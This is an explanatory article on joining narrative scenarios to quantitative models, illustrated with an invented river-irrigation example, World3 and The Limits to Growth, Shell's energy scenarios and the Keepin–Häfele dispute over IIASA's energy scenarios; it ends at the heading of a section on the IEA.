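# Story-and-model scenarios: joining narratives of the future to quantitative models

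## What it means to join a story to a model

A story-and-model scenario describes a possible future in both words and numbers, which are meant to agree. An early and famous case is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about population, industry and natural resources. Energy analysts and environmental researchers developed the practice over the following decades, and between 2024 and 2026 several groups published scenarios of artificial intelligence (AI) alongside calculations of computing power, research speed and economic growth. A calculation may reveal that the events in a story cannot all happen together, but numbers can also make a story look better founded than it is. Which happens depends a good deal on the order in which people did the work, and on what they did when the words and the numbers disagreed.

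The word "scenario" has a fairly settled meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2023) defines it as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on mutually consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the pace of technological change. An older IPCC glossary, reproduced on the wiki of the Openmod Initiative, a community of energy modellers, adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

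A storyline is a written account of how a future unfolds and why, with or without numbers. A model is a set of equations or rules that calculates outputs from inputs people supply. Every model leaves out most of the world. The US Environmental Protection Agency defines a model as a "simplification of reality" that people build to gain insight into a few chosen features of a system.

### A river with too little water

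In an invented storyline about a dry region, the government backs its farmers, irrigated land expands to 500,000 hectares, and the river that waters the fields stays healthy. Most readers would find this plausible. A modeller then builds a very simple model to go with it, assuming that each hectare uses 6,000 cubic metres of water a year and that the river carries 5 cubic kilometres a year. Multiplying area by water use shows that the farms take 3 billion cubic metres, or 3 cubic kilometres, from the river each year, which leaves 2. The river's ecology needs 3, so the river falls 1 cubic kilometre a year short of what it needs to stay healthy as the storyline describes.

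The figure of 6,000 might come from calibration. The modeller enters the irrigated area and river flow of past years, then adjusts the water use per hectare until the model reproduces the flows measured downstream in those years. Because calibration relies on past data, the figure may not hold once crops, prices or the climate have changed.

The river example lacks consistency, which is agreement between the words of a storyline and the inputs and outputs of its model. Kosow (2015), *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, divides the check into two steps, first whether the inputs match the storyline and, if they do, whether the outputs match it too. In the river example the inputs match, since the model used the storyline's figure of 500,000 hectares, but the output does not. Comparing the storyline with the table of inputs alone would miss the problem.

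The people responsible for this scenario can respond in four ways. One is to change the story. At 6,000 cubic metres a hectare, the river's spare 2 cubic kilometres will water about 333,000 hectares, so they can either stop the expansion there or have the farms prosper while the river declines.

They can change an input instead. If farms used 4,000 cubic metres per hectare, the full 500,000 hectares would take 2 cubic kilometres and the sums would work. But the story then needs a reason for cutting water use by a third, perhaps drip irrigation that somebody paid for or a water price that farmers came to accept. Without such a reason, the modeller has just picked the number that removes the problem, and readers who see only the finished scenario can't tell that this happened.

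Questioning the model is also legitimate. The subtraction treats all the water that reaches the fields as lost to the river, but in many places some of it drains back. If a third of it did, the river would again carry its 3 cubic kilometres, at least below the point where the water returns. A closer look can also make the result worse. An annual total hides shortages in the dry months, when crops need the most water and the river carries the least. A team that examines its model only when it dislikes the output will stop looking once it finds the drainage, and so miss the dry season.

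Or they can publish the disagreement, leaving the storyline unchanged and stating that, on the model's assumptions, it needs 1 cubic kilometre more water than the river has. Kosow considers this reasonable and notes that scenario builders may have very good reasons to accept an inconsistency. In the river case, the shortfall may be the most useful thing a water ministry could learn from the exercise.

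A team that changes the story, an input or the model will normally run the calculation again. An iteration is one round in which the story sets the inputs and people use the results to revise something. The World Water Vision was an international exercise of the late 1990s on the world's fresh water in 2025. Alcamo (2008), who sat on its scenario panel, reports in *The SAS Approach* that the teams repeated the whole sequence of storyline, inputs and model runs twice. Energy researchers recommend iteration more often than they carry it out.

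### What the story supplies and what the model supplies

The World Water Vision also shows what a storyline can add to a model. In its business-as-usual scenario, the world's irrigated area grows by only 5 to 10 per cent between 1995 and 2025. In the storyline, growth is slow because investors do not put up the money and vigorous protests make most large dam projects controversial. A modeller can enter 5 or 10 per cent, but water-balance equations do not represent protest movements, so motives, institutions and unwelcome surprises have to come from an account of how people behave.

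In *Socio-technical scenarios as a methodological tool to explore social and political feasibility*, Geels, McMeekin and Pfluger make the same complaint about models of low-carbon energy. They argue that these models include little about the people and organisations that would carry out a transition, or about whether voters and neighbours would accept it. The models also represent change as a smooth curve that policymakers steer from outside, although policymakers are part of the system and other actors influence them. Modellers often remark that some level of capacity "would require stronger policies" without explaining how a government would come to adopt them, which is something a story can explain.

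A model does calculations that a writer can skip in prose. It tracks stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, such as the water in a reservoir. It checks all the uses of a limited budget against the same total, a check that exposes the problem in the river story. It also compounds growth. A writer may describe irrigated land as growing at "a steady" 3 per cent a year without noticing that this doubles it in about 24 years. Alcamo recalls that members of the World Water Vision panel who wanted numbers argued partly that calculations could check the many views that the storylines brought together. The teams did use calculations to test whether assumptions about population and the economy fitted statements about future water use.

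Storylines and models both rest on unstated assumptions. Alcamo points out that the assumptions behind a storyline mostly stay in the heads of the people who wrote it, while a model's equations are at least written down. But Kosow cites earlier research which found that even publicly available models rest on hundreds of implicit assumptions, many of them only partly documented. A model also always depends on some story about society. An energy model, for example, needs inputs on population, lifestyles and the economy. Prehofer, Kosow and colleagues (2021) observe in *Linking qualitative scenarios with quantitative energy models* that where nobody has written a storyline, these inputs draw implicitly on the modellers' own picture of society. Even if each figure comes from a respectable source, the figures together may describe a society that could not exist.

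Kosow stresses that a simulation can check only the parts of a storyline that the model also covers. The river model can test whether there is enough water for a storyline's hectares, but not whether a government that depends on farmers' votes would ever raise the price of water. A storyline with 300,000 hectares would fit the model and could still be wrong about everything else. Since nobody can observe the future, Kosow treats consistency as a substitute for checking against facts, necessary but not sufficient for a plausible scenario.

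A story and a model can also agree on results while assuming different causes. Suppose that in the storyline farmers use less water whenever the river runs low, while the model fixes their use at 6,000 cubic metres per hectare. Both could still produce the same river flow in the final year. Kosow found something like this in a project on Lima's water supply up to 2040. The simulator's inputs and outputs were "somewhat" in line with the storylines, but the team had compared the causal assumptions behind the two only tacitly and in places.

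### Four ways of joining them

People may run the model first and draw the story from its results, or write the story first and use it to set the model's inputs. They may also produce the two in parallel and compare them, or finish the story and then check it with a model. Geels and colleagues give a similar list for energy research, taken mostly from a 2014 article by McDowall. Many projects combine these approaches.

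In their own study of British electricity, they wrote stories to fit existing model results. They started from model pathways that cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050. They compared the spread of each technology on those pathways with what had happened in Britain between 2000 and 2015, when onshore wind, nuclear power and others had run into difficulties. Where the two differed, they wrote storylines in which new policies, alliances and public attitudes overcome the difficulties. Because such stories are written to agree with the model's numbers, their agreement is no evidence for the numbers. Readers can still ask whether anyone would behave as the storyline requires, which can be a hard test.

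When the story sets the inputs, somebody has to turn words into values. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007) describes this step as interpreting the storyline, often subjectively and by relying on expert judgement. Some teams make the step more explicit with fuzzy sets, which match a word such as "high" to a range of numbers and let a value belong to that range only partly. The model then calculates the consequences of the inputs but does not test them. Geels and colleagues report the criticism that such scenarios can be circular: it is hardly surprising that the world meets its climate targets in a future with environmentalist values, international cooperation and high growth. Whether anyone notices a conflict between story and model also depends on what the storyline includes. If the river story had not mentioned the river's health, the model would have returned the same 2 cubic kilometres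 and nobody would have seen a conflict.

Parallel work puts the story and the model on a more equal footing. Geels and colleagues describe it as a dialogue in which each method may reveal something the other misses and neither overrides the other. Agreement should count for more here because nobody derived one part from the other, but only if different people produce them. If the same few authors write the story and choose the model's inputs, both parts can reflect the same hunch, and their agreement can be mistaken for independent support. Prehofer and colleagues compared three energy projects and found two designs for linking qualitative scenarios to an energy model. The essential difference between the designs was the balance of power between the scenarios and the model.

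A story is most clearly open to being found wrong when it is written first and checked against a model later, which is also a common arrangement. *A “Scope, Simulation and Story” approach to identify future spatial development scenarios* (Roman, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2025) observes that planners who begin with storylines typically use simulation models only to evaluate scenarios they have already written. Kok and Van Delden (2009) studied a real case similar to the river example, a watershed in Spain. Participants in two local workshops produced three land-use scenarios, which the researchers then quantified with a spatial model. The researchers recommend using the model's output to check whether the stories are consistent.

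Such checks do catch errors. *Linking a storyline with multiple models* (Trutnevyte et al., 2014) translated a detailed storyline about the British power system up to 2050 into a common set of targets and compared it with insights from six power system models and two appraisal techniques. The comparison did not support many of the targets. The storyline had demand falling too far and marine energy growing too much, and it treated carbon capture and storage as harder to replace than the models did. It also understated the importance of nuclear power, cables to the rest of Europe, and the back-up capacity needed to balance supply and demand. These mismatches are better evidence of error than a conflict with one model would be, because a single model's quirks are less likely to explain them. But Geels and colleagues object that using models to test feasibility assumes the models are unproblematic,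 and the river example shows why that assumption needs checking.

Joseph Alcamo's Story-and-Simulation procedure combines two of these arrangements. A panel's storylines set the model's inputs, the results serve as a check on the storylines, and the panel and modelers revise their work in rounds. *Polyscene* (2026), a system for automated scenario planning, goes further and merges story and model. Each narrative is a plan that a computer can execute, and an outcome counts only if some plan reaches it within a budget. The drawbacks are that somebody must first build a planning model of the topic and that the narratives do not read as fluent prose.

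Finished scenarios seldom make it obvious which of these things happened. The authors may have written the story on page one last, and they may have compiled the table of inputs after settling on the ending. *The Limits to Growth*, the IPCC's emission scenarios and the AI scenarios of the 2020s all present stories alongside numbers. How far the numbers support the story in each case depends on which part the authors had first and what they changed after seeing the results.

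## The Limits to Growth and World3: a story read out of a model

The account of growth, overshoot and collapse that made *The Limits to Growth* famous describes curves that the World3 computer model had already produced.

The work began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants concerned about the long-term future. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went to one of its meetings in 1970. According to *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012), he sketched a model of the world economy and environment on the flight home. The sketch became World2, which Forrester published in his 1971 book, *World Dynamics*. Meanwhile, his former student Dennis Meadows assembled a team to build a second model, World3, for the Club. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented its results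 to general readers. Critics often attacked the two models together, though World3 has more causal links and represents its delays explicitly.

### How World3 works

World3 has five main sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each contains stocks, and flows fill or drain them. Births add to the population and deaths subtract from it. The stock of non-renewable resources has only an outflow, so it can never rise. For every stock the computer applies the same kind of equation, step after step from 1900 to 2100:

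stock now = stock before + length of time step × (inflow − outflow)

For industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, the inflow is investment and the outflow is depreciation. The team assumed that this capital lasts 14 years on average and that three units of it produce one unit of output a year. So 100 units of capital yield about 33 units of output a year, and about 7 units wear out. If society invests a quarter of its output (an illustrative figure), the stock gains about 8 units and loses 7, and industry grows. If the mines become so depleted that 30 of the 100 units are needed to obtain raw materials, the other 70 yield only about 23 units of output. Investing a quarter of that adds just under 6 units, which is less than the 7 that wear out, so the stock shrinks even though society still invests the same share of its output.

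Growth in World3 comes from reinforcing feedback loops. Capital produces output, and part of that output becomes more capital. Similarly, more people have more children. Balancing loops work against both kinds of growth, but they act late. If population outgrows the food supply, for example, food per person falls and the death rate rises. Meadows and colleagues note that some cancer-causing pollutants take up to 20 years to affect health, and that a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below replacement level. A fast-growing stock can therefore exceed what the environment can support well before anything slows it.

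Hayes, who translated the program line by line, counts about 150 equations, of which only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. Most of the rest are links, such as the effect of health services on life expectancy. The model also contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values that somebody had to estimate, and some were little more than guesses. The team had almost no global data on how pollution affects life expectancy, for example. They tried several curves, found that the overall pattern of the results hardly changed, and chose one in which ten times the pollution level of the time does almost nothing and a hundred times does great harm. They argued that leaving the effect out would have been a bigger mistake.

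### From curves to stories

The "standard run" assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, as it did in reality, while industrial output, food and services per person grow exponentially. In 1970 about 95 per cent of the resources present in 1900 remain in the ground, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

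But the rate of use keeps growing. As mines run down, extraction takes ever more capital, until investment can no longer replace the machines that wear out. Industry then shrinks, and farming and health care decline with it because they depend on its fertiliser, energy and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, which worsens the shortages, then falls once hunger and poor health care push up the death rate. The team left the vertical scales off the published graph so that readers would look at the shape of the curves rather than particular values. According to EncycloReader's copy of Wikipedia's article on World3, the project's technical report shows industrial output and food per person both peaking in 2015, and population peaking at seven billion in 2030.

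The team then doubled the world's resources in the model, in case they had underestimated them. Growth still ended in collapse, this time because of pollution. In most of the later runs, they tried to remove whatever had ended growth before, and they wrote a new explanation each time.

| What the team assumed | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| No major change (the standard run) | Depletion of resources |
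| Twice the resources | Pollution, which raises the death rate |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts new materials per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once all arable land is in use |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution, because industry grows fourfold |
| Recycling and pollution control, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without birth control |
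| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution at once |

Doubling the resources makes so little difference partly because use keeps growing. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use lasts about 61 years, and one twice as large lasts about 78.

The stories follow the curves closely. Nobody had written down in advance what ought to happen once recycling began, so a conflict like the one over the river could not arise. In places, though, the stories go beyond what the model calculates. In the team's explanation of the standard run, resource prices rise as mines run out, but World3 does not calculate prices. Its equations only make extraction take more capital. The team also did not model how people would change their behaviour once decline set in, and they say that the model is valid only up to the point where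 growth ends and collapse begins. Readers remember the collapse best, though the team made their weakest claims about it. They insist that none of the outputs is a prediction, yet in their first conclusion they call a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" the most probable result if present trends continue.

For the last group of runs, the modellers started from the world they wanted, one that avoids sudden collapse and meets everyone's basic needs, and looked for assumptions that would produce it. Holding population constant from 1975 was not enough, because capital kept growing until resources ran short. Holding both population and capital constant gave a world that was stable for a time and then declined as resources ran short. Stability lasted longer when they also cut resource use and pollution per unit of output by three-quarters, made capital last longer, moved spending from goods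 to services, and put more capital into food and soil.

Here the team did begin with verbal descriptions, such as a society that values food for everyone, and turned them into changes in the equations. They then relaxed the strictest assumptions about population and capital and compared starting the policies in 1975 with starting them in 2000. The later start led to more pollution and severe depletion of resources. The book's call for urgency is based partly on this comparison.

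### Whether the collapse was in the assumptions

According to Hayes, the most carefully argued rebuttal was *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex. Two members of the group summarised their case in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974). They report that World3's results depend much more on the numbers for capital and resources than on the others, and they consider the evidence for those numbers weak. The ratio of three units of capital to one of output came from an American study. The division of investment between industry, services and farming came from data on 58 non-communist countries in a single year, 1968.

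The model's results can depend heavily on a single number, such as the 14-year lifetime of capital. When Meadows tried 21 years, the model put the world's collapse in 1970, because longer-lasting capital accumulates faster and reaches the limits sooner. No collapse had happened, so he concluded that 14 was probably right. Julien and Freeman complain that he did not discuss it further. His test was a kind of calibration, but ruling out 21 years does not establish 14, and changing some other constant might also have postponed the collapse.

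Meadows and colleagues answered complaints about thin data by arguing that the structure of the feedback loops determines whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, while the numbers mostly affect when. The 21-year test fits this claim, because the collapse moved by decades but still happened. But if they are right, the prediction of collapse depends on whether the structure is correct, and the critics thought it left out prices and most of technology.

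When a metal becomes scarce and its price rises, people tend to use less of it, look for more, or switch to something else. Meadows's group replied that a shortage raises prices and higher prices bring a social response, so a model can go straight from the shortage to the response. Julien and Freeman objected that price changes have psychological effects of their own, which often amplify the change in supply. The group's shortcut is reasonable only if the model's response is as strong as the one prices would cause. In the standard run, the main response to scarce resources is to put more capital into extracting them.

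The Meadows group explained that World3 has no single variable for technology because birth control pills and high-yield grain act on different parts of the system. They therefore entered each technology separately, often with assumptions they thought generous. But many of these were one-off changes, such as the cut to a quarter in 1975. Two doublings of industrial output cancel a fourfold improvement, and at 4 per cent growth they take about 35 years. An improvement of a few per cent every year could keep pace with growth for as long as it continued. The Meadows group believed that technical progress had reached diminishing returns and could no longer offset rising costs. Julien and Freeman replied that nobody knew the new long-term trends.

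William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, joined the dispute in 1973 with "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". The chemist Ugo Bardi, who has called for the rehabilitation of *The Limits to Growth*, points out that Nordhaus targeted Forrester's World2, although his attack broadly covered World3 too. World2 calculates the death rate by multiplying a "normal" rate by four factors, for living standards, food, pollution and crowding, each read from a table. The data behind such tables often covered short periods or only industrial countries.

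Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) answered Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*. In an interview with the journalist Willem Oltmans (1974), published in *On Growth*, Forrester said he felt much the same about his critics as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had complained that most reviews of his latest book rested on misunderstanding or an unwillingness to face the issues. Allen (1975), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model. Nordhaus said in an interview printed in *Debate sobre el crecimiento* that Forrester and Meadows's real contribution was the attempt to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

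He returned to the subject when Meadows's team published an updated World3 in 1992. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, worked from a copy of the program and found seven changes, several of them only new values for old relationships. He then wrote down a much smaller growth model and asked what would make decline unavoidable. He found four "lethal conditions", any one of which is enough:

- production cannot do without a resource that is running out;
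- food production cannot do without land, which is fixed;
- population grows whenever incomes rise, until people are back at subsistence;
- pollution builds up in proportion to output and has a catastrophic threshold.

World3 satisfies all four conditions, each of which depends on the absence of continuing technological progress. Doubling the resources or the crop yields removes none of them, so by this argument the runs in the table were bound to end badly. This was the clearest reason any critic gave for thinking that the model's assumptions determined its result.

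Nordhaus then showed how easily the result reverses. He added steady technological progress and assumed that capital and labour can substitute for land and resources. Output per person then grows as long as

h > (1 − ω − δ)n + λμ

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth, μ is the share of the remaining resources used each year, and ω, δ and λ are the weights of labour, capital and resources in production. He set the weights at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, population growth at 1 per cent and resource use at 0.5 per cent. Progress then has to exceed only 0.25 per cent a year, and in developed countries it had historically run at 1 to 2 per cent.

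The growth Nordhaus finds also follows from his assumptions, because his formula never requires a minimum amount of any resource. He acknowledged this, calling the question an empirical one and writing that critics would have gone too far if they had said decline could not happen. He also accepted that even a perfect price system could not prevent decline if one of the lethal conditions held.

Nordhaus also found a mismatch between the story and the numbers. In the 1992 book, a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person a year can be as comfortable as Europe was in 1990. Nordhaus noted that income per person in Portugal, the poorest country in Western Europe, was then almost $8,000. Dennis Meadows answered that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that this was still too low by a factor of 11, and he could find no output for consumer goods in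 the model. If he was right, this part of the story described something the model had not calculated.

### Comparing the runs with later data

Hayes reports that Graham Turner found a close match between the model's results and data for 1970 to 2000. Across Turner's comparisons, published in 2008 and 2014, the data came closest to a scenario that ends in collapse. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios that make different assumptions about technology, resources and society. The website Resilience describes the standard run as still a good fit in her update, but this means little unless the other runs fit clearly worse.

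Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and searched for parameter values that would make a 2005 version of World3 better match data on world development. The recalibrated model overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, much as the standard run does, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The parameters they had to change most included capital lifetime, which had troubled the Sussex group, and the delay before pollution takes effect.

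These matches are weaker evidence than they look. The team built World3 to reproduce the growth of 1900 to 1970, and the runs with new policies are the same as those without them until the policies begin, mostly in 1975. The standard run and the run with doubled resources start with different amounts in the ground, but this hardly affects population, food or industry for decades. To tell the runs apart before growth turns to decline, a researcher would need to know how much of the world's resources remains and how much lasting pollution has built up. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), who calibrated World3 to the years 1995 to 2012 in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, point out that neither is easy to determine from the available data.

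Nordhaus gives a small example of the same problem. He ran a simple population model with three sets of parameters. Output per person grew exponentially at first in all three cases, then kept growing in the first, rose and fell regularly in the second and fluctuated unpredictably in the third. Someone with data from only the early years could not have told which case applied. Recalibrating World3 does not solve this problem, because the added data still come from years of growth and the collapse still comes from the model's structure.

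The peaks in World3's runs are a better test of the model than the years of growth, and some have already proved wrong. In the baseline run of the 1992 update, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over the next three decades, but in reality it rose. World population passed eight billion in 2022, although the technical report's run has it peaking at seven billion in 2030. Defenders can reply that Meadows and colleagues never considered the exact timing meaningful. But if a late peak is not evidence against the model, a good match during the years of growth should be only weak evidence for it.

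Later writers have been less cautious about dates. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a post on the Seneca Effect blog, adds motor vehicle production figures to a chart from the recalibration and uses the model to date the collapse. Another post, *Limits to Growth Update*, reports a new evaluation which found that the 1972 analysis got the direction right, but that the decline is later and more gradual than the analysis projected.

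In Resilience's reading of the standard run, world industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, so the next ten years should be more informative than the last fifty. If output keeps rising over that decade, that will count against the standard run. Because a war or a financial crisis could cause a similar fall, a fall would support the run only if it happened for the reason given in the model, which is that resource extraction takes so much capital that industry can no longer replace its machines.

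## Energy scenarios at Shell, IIASA and the IEA

Energy planners took up scenarios in the same years as World3, but most did not derive their stories from a model's results. At the oil company Shell, writers settle the story first and it is then quantified with a model. At the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, a scenario is mainly a rule about which policies to count. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna that brought together scientists from East and West, relied on a chain of models. Two researchers working there found that the chain's results mostly reproduced what its users had put in.

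### Shell: figures for a story

Pierre Wack, a French planner, led Shell's early scenario work in London. In the early 1970s his team asked what the Gulf's oil-exporting governments would gain by pumping more oil every year. Some had huge reserves and more income than they could spend at home, so the team described a future in which they held back output and the price jumped. Shell's managers heard this story before the price jumped in late 1973. Wack cared more about changing how managers thought than about any single figure. Shell still gives this as the purpose of its scenarios in *What could the future of energy look like?*, a podcast episode about them.

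The company's World Energy Model came later. Shell says in a brochure that the model is designed "to put numbers to long-term scenario stories" and covers 100 years, 100 countries and regions, and 18 energy sources. Shell (2017) counts 75 inputs that vary between scenarios. They fall under six drivers, which Shell's *World Energy Model* page lists as population, economic growth, environmental pressures, technology, available resources and consumer choices.

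The calculation starts with people and their incomes. Erdmann explains in *The Energy Ladder* that people who emerge from poverty buy things such as cars and fridges, and the model calculates the resulting demand in 14 sectors. These people want an energy service, such as a journey or a cold fridge, and use fuel only to get it. Slides by Haigh (2021) split the growth of world energy use into the same steps, from GDP to energy services, then to the "final" energy that users buy, and then to the "primary" energy that producers must extract or capture.

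Suppose 100 million people each drive 5,000 kilometres a year, half of them in petrol cars that use 2.5 megajoules per kilometre and half in electric cars that use 0.7. All figures in this example are illustrative. The petrol cars need 0.625 exajoules of fuel and the electric cars 0.175 exajoules of electricity. If power stations turn half of their fuel's energy into electricity, they burn 0.35 exajoules of fuel to supply the electric cars. At 70 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule, the petrol cars emit about 44 million tonnes, while the power stations' emissions depend on what they burn. The number of drivers and the share of electric cars have to come from the story. The rest of this calculation is multiplication, though Shell's model also includes prices and limits on resources.

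Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) adds a scenario called Surge, in which AI drives a wave of economic growth. In another, Archipelagos, worries about resources, borders and trade hold back technology. The third, Horizon, is normative, meaning that Shell starts from a goal, net-zero emissions by 2050 and warming of 1.5°C at the end of the century, and asks what the world would have to do to reach it.

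In *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (Wood, 2025), AI affects GDP by changing GDP per worker, which is multiplied by the number of workers to give the total. If AI added one percentage point a year to the growth of GDP per worker (again an illustrative figure), the economy would be about 28 per cent larger after 25 years than it would be otherwise. The energy model then calculates how much a richer population would drive, heat and buy. The scenario writers assume the productivity gain, so the model cannot test whether AI will produce it.

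Surge is the richer world and would normally use more energy, yet Shell (2026) reports on its blog that it reaches net-zero emissions in 2080 and limits warming to 2°C in 2100, against about 2.5°C in Archipelagos. This is because, in the storyline, richer people care more about the environment, which prompts governments to act, while technology companies build energy equipment in large factories and pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air. A writer could just as plausibly have had the richer world burn more gas, and the same model would presumably have shown more warming. The model can show that Surge's energy supply is internally consistent, but it doesn't include the link between wealth and greener politics on which the scenario's climate outcome depends. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps the same three scenarios.

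### IIASA: a chain of models

IIASA's energy study ran from 1973 to 1980 under the physicist Wolf Häfele, with more than 140 scientists from 20 countries. *Energy in a Finite World* presented the results in 1981. Its two main scenarios, High and Low, covered the years to 2030 and differed mainly in economic growth. The team used three models to calculate each scenario for seven world regions.

The first, MEDEE-2, estimated energy demand from assumptions about population, economic growth, lifestyles and efficiency. MESSAGE then calculated the cheapest way to meet that demand within limits on mining, imports and how fast power stations could be built. A third model, IMPACT, calculated how much capital, land, water and labour the new energy supply would need. In the published diagram, these results fed back into the assumptions about economic growth, and the calculation was repeated until all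 the results were consistent.

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to work on the models and later investigated them. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, took the demand for electricity and liquid fuels as given and tried to reproduce the supply with a hand calculator. Coal was the simplest case. For the region that included Western Europe, Japan and Australia, the modellers had entered a ceiling on coal mining of 550 gigawatt-years in 1980, rising to 1,000 from 2015. (A gigawatt-year is the energy that one gigawatt of power delivers in a year.) In the High scenario, MESSAGE's figures for coal matched the ceiling throughout. The region had about twice as much cheap coal as the ceilings allowed it to mine by 2030, so the ceilings alone determined its coal output.

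For electricity, Keepin ranked the sources by their assumed cost per kilowatt-year: hydropower at $85, conventional nuclear reactors at $136, fast breeder reactors (which produce more nuclear fuel than they use) at $143, and coal at just over $150. He took as much of each source as the limits allowed, cheapest first, until he had met the demand. For the same region, his sketch matched the published High scenario up to 2010 and differed slightly after that, because MESSAGE includes a penalty for leaving coal plants idle.

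Keepin showed that choosing the demand, costs and ceilings nearly settled the supply side of the scenarios, but he did not check how MEDEE-2 had arrived at the demand. He also found that the celebrated loop had never been closed. According to the book, the link from IMPACT back to MEDEE-2 existed only "in theory". The book's two examples of feedback concern such matters as raising the share of gas in fossil-fuel heating from 60 to 70 per cent. The feedback did not include the cost of oil or of power stations.

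Keepin also found that small changes in cost could overturn the energy mix. The breeder reactor's large role depended on a single step in the price of uranium. In the High scenario for Western Europe and its partners, the cheap uranium runs out around 2005, which raises the cost of electricity from a conventional reactor from $136 to $146. The breeder, at $143, is then about 2 per cent cheaper, and MESSAGE adds breeders as fast as its limits allow. For Latin America, the modellers had put only 1.6 per cent of the uranium in the cheap category. Keepin calculated that with 8.7 per cent in that category, the Low scenario would contain no breeders before 2030.

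The IIASA team had tested the effect of doubling all electricity costs and found that demand fell by 8 per cent. But doubling every cost left the ranking of the sources unchanged, and that ranking decided the mix. To change the ranking, Keepin made nuclear power 16 per cent more expensive in the Low scenario for North America and raised the limit on coal mining by what he described as 7 per cent. He calculated that these changes eliminated nuclear power from the mix.

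Häfele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner then made the same two changes in MESSAGE. They report in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios? A Rebuttal* (1984) that the run took about five minutes and that nuclear power remained in the results.

| North America, Low scenario, electricity in 2030 | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Published scenario | 8% | 77% |
| Keepin's hand calculation | 85% | 0% |
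| MESSAGE, nuclear 16% dearer and coal limit 7% higher | about 60% | about 25% |

They also found that the difference arose because Keepin had compared totals over the whole fifty years and had used a coal limit for 2030 almost 40 per cent above the original. When they entered that higher limit, nuclear power still made up about 3 per cent of the total. Their criticism was fair, because a 40 per cent increase is not minor. In an earlier discussion, Keepin had also let coal replace nuclear power in Western Europe and its partners, although the region was already mining and importing all the coal it could.

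Yet the defenders' own run supports much of Keepin's complaint. When nuclear power was made 16 per cent more expensive and the coal limit raised by only 7 per cent, the model's nuclear output fell by two-thirds and its coal-fired output rose sevenfold. Real costs had already moved further than that. Keepin notes that by 1982 electricity from both coal and nuclear stations cost more than twice what the study had assumed, and that in parts of the United States nuclear power had become more expensive than coal.

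Häfele and Rogner argued that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which was to keep a large body of assumptions consistent, not to forecast. They knew that this kind of model switches abruptly between options, and they pointed out that an answer looks trivial once somebody has found it. They said the ceilings were more than guesses, because coal experts had worked out what each part of a region could mine and ship, and earlier stages of the study had examined resources in detail. They considered the informal judgements made between one model and the next "a virtue, not a vice". They defended the breeder reactor because they had concluded, before the modelling began, that uranium for conventional reactors would run short after 2020 or 2030.

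This is a good defence of the study as informed judgement, but a weaker one of the claims its leaders made for the scenarios. Häfele had called it a "robust" observation that nuclear power would supply close to 23 per cent of the world's energy in 2030 in both scenarios. By Keepin's count, that meant finishing a large reactor every four to six days for fifty years. If the case for the breeder came from a prior judgement about uranium, the breeder's appearance in MESSAGE added no evidence for that judgement.

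The sociologist Brian Wynne asked whether Keepin was holding the study to a standard it had never claimed to meet. In Wynne (1983), *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, he recalls that colleagues treated Keepin as a bright young man who had laboriously discovered what everybody in the field already knew. Wynne checked this claim against the study's publications and the views of outside experts, and found it untrue. He thought the team's biases no less legitimate than anyone else's, but objected that they had passed through the models almost uncorrected and that the team then made strong claims to objectivity. Both men published their analyses in the journal *Policy Sciences*, Keepin (1984) as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* and Wynne (1984) as *The institutional context of science, models, and policy*.

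By then the IIASA group had published a new diagram of its method, in which the models play a small part and people make the main adjustments by hand. A more recent article, *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making*, still uses the study to illustrate how models can create too much certainty about some policies and so close off others.

In *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*, Leo Schrattenholzer (1992), a member of the original team, found that the Low scenario had followed world energy use quite closely up to 1990. After that, it mostly stayed within the range of newer projections. The main exception was nuclear power, which the scenario put at no less than three times the 1992 median projection for 2020. The assumptions about growth and lifestyles, which mostly determined total energy use, held up well. The mix of sources depended on the costs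 and limits that Keepin had questioned.

The study had contained a warning about this. Another of its models, which fitted simple curves to the way one fuel had replaced another since 1850, suggested that nuclear power had been growing faster than any earlier energy source. Schrattenholzer writes that the designers did not take this sign seriously in the scenarios. He also recalls that, although the scenarios were officially not predictions, the designers privately saw a 50 per cent chance that real energy demand would end up between High and Low, which is close to a forecast.

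### The IEA: a scenario as a rule about policy

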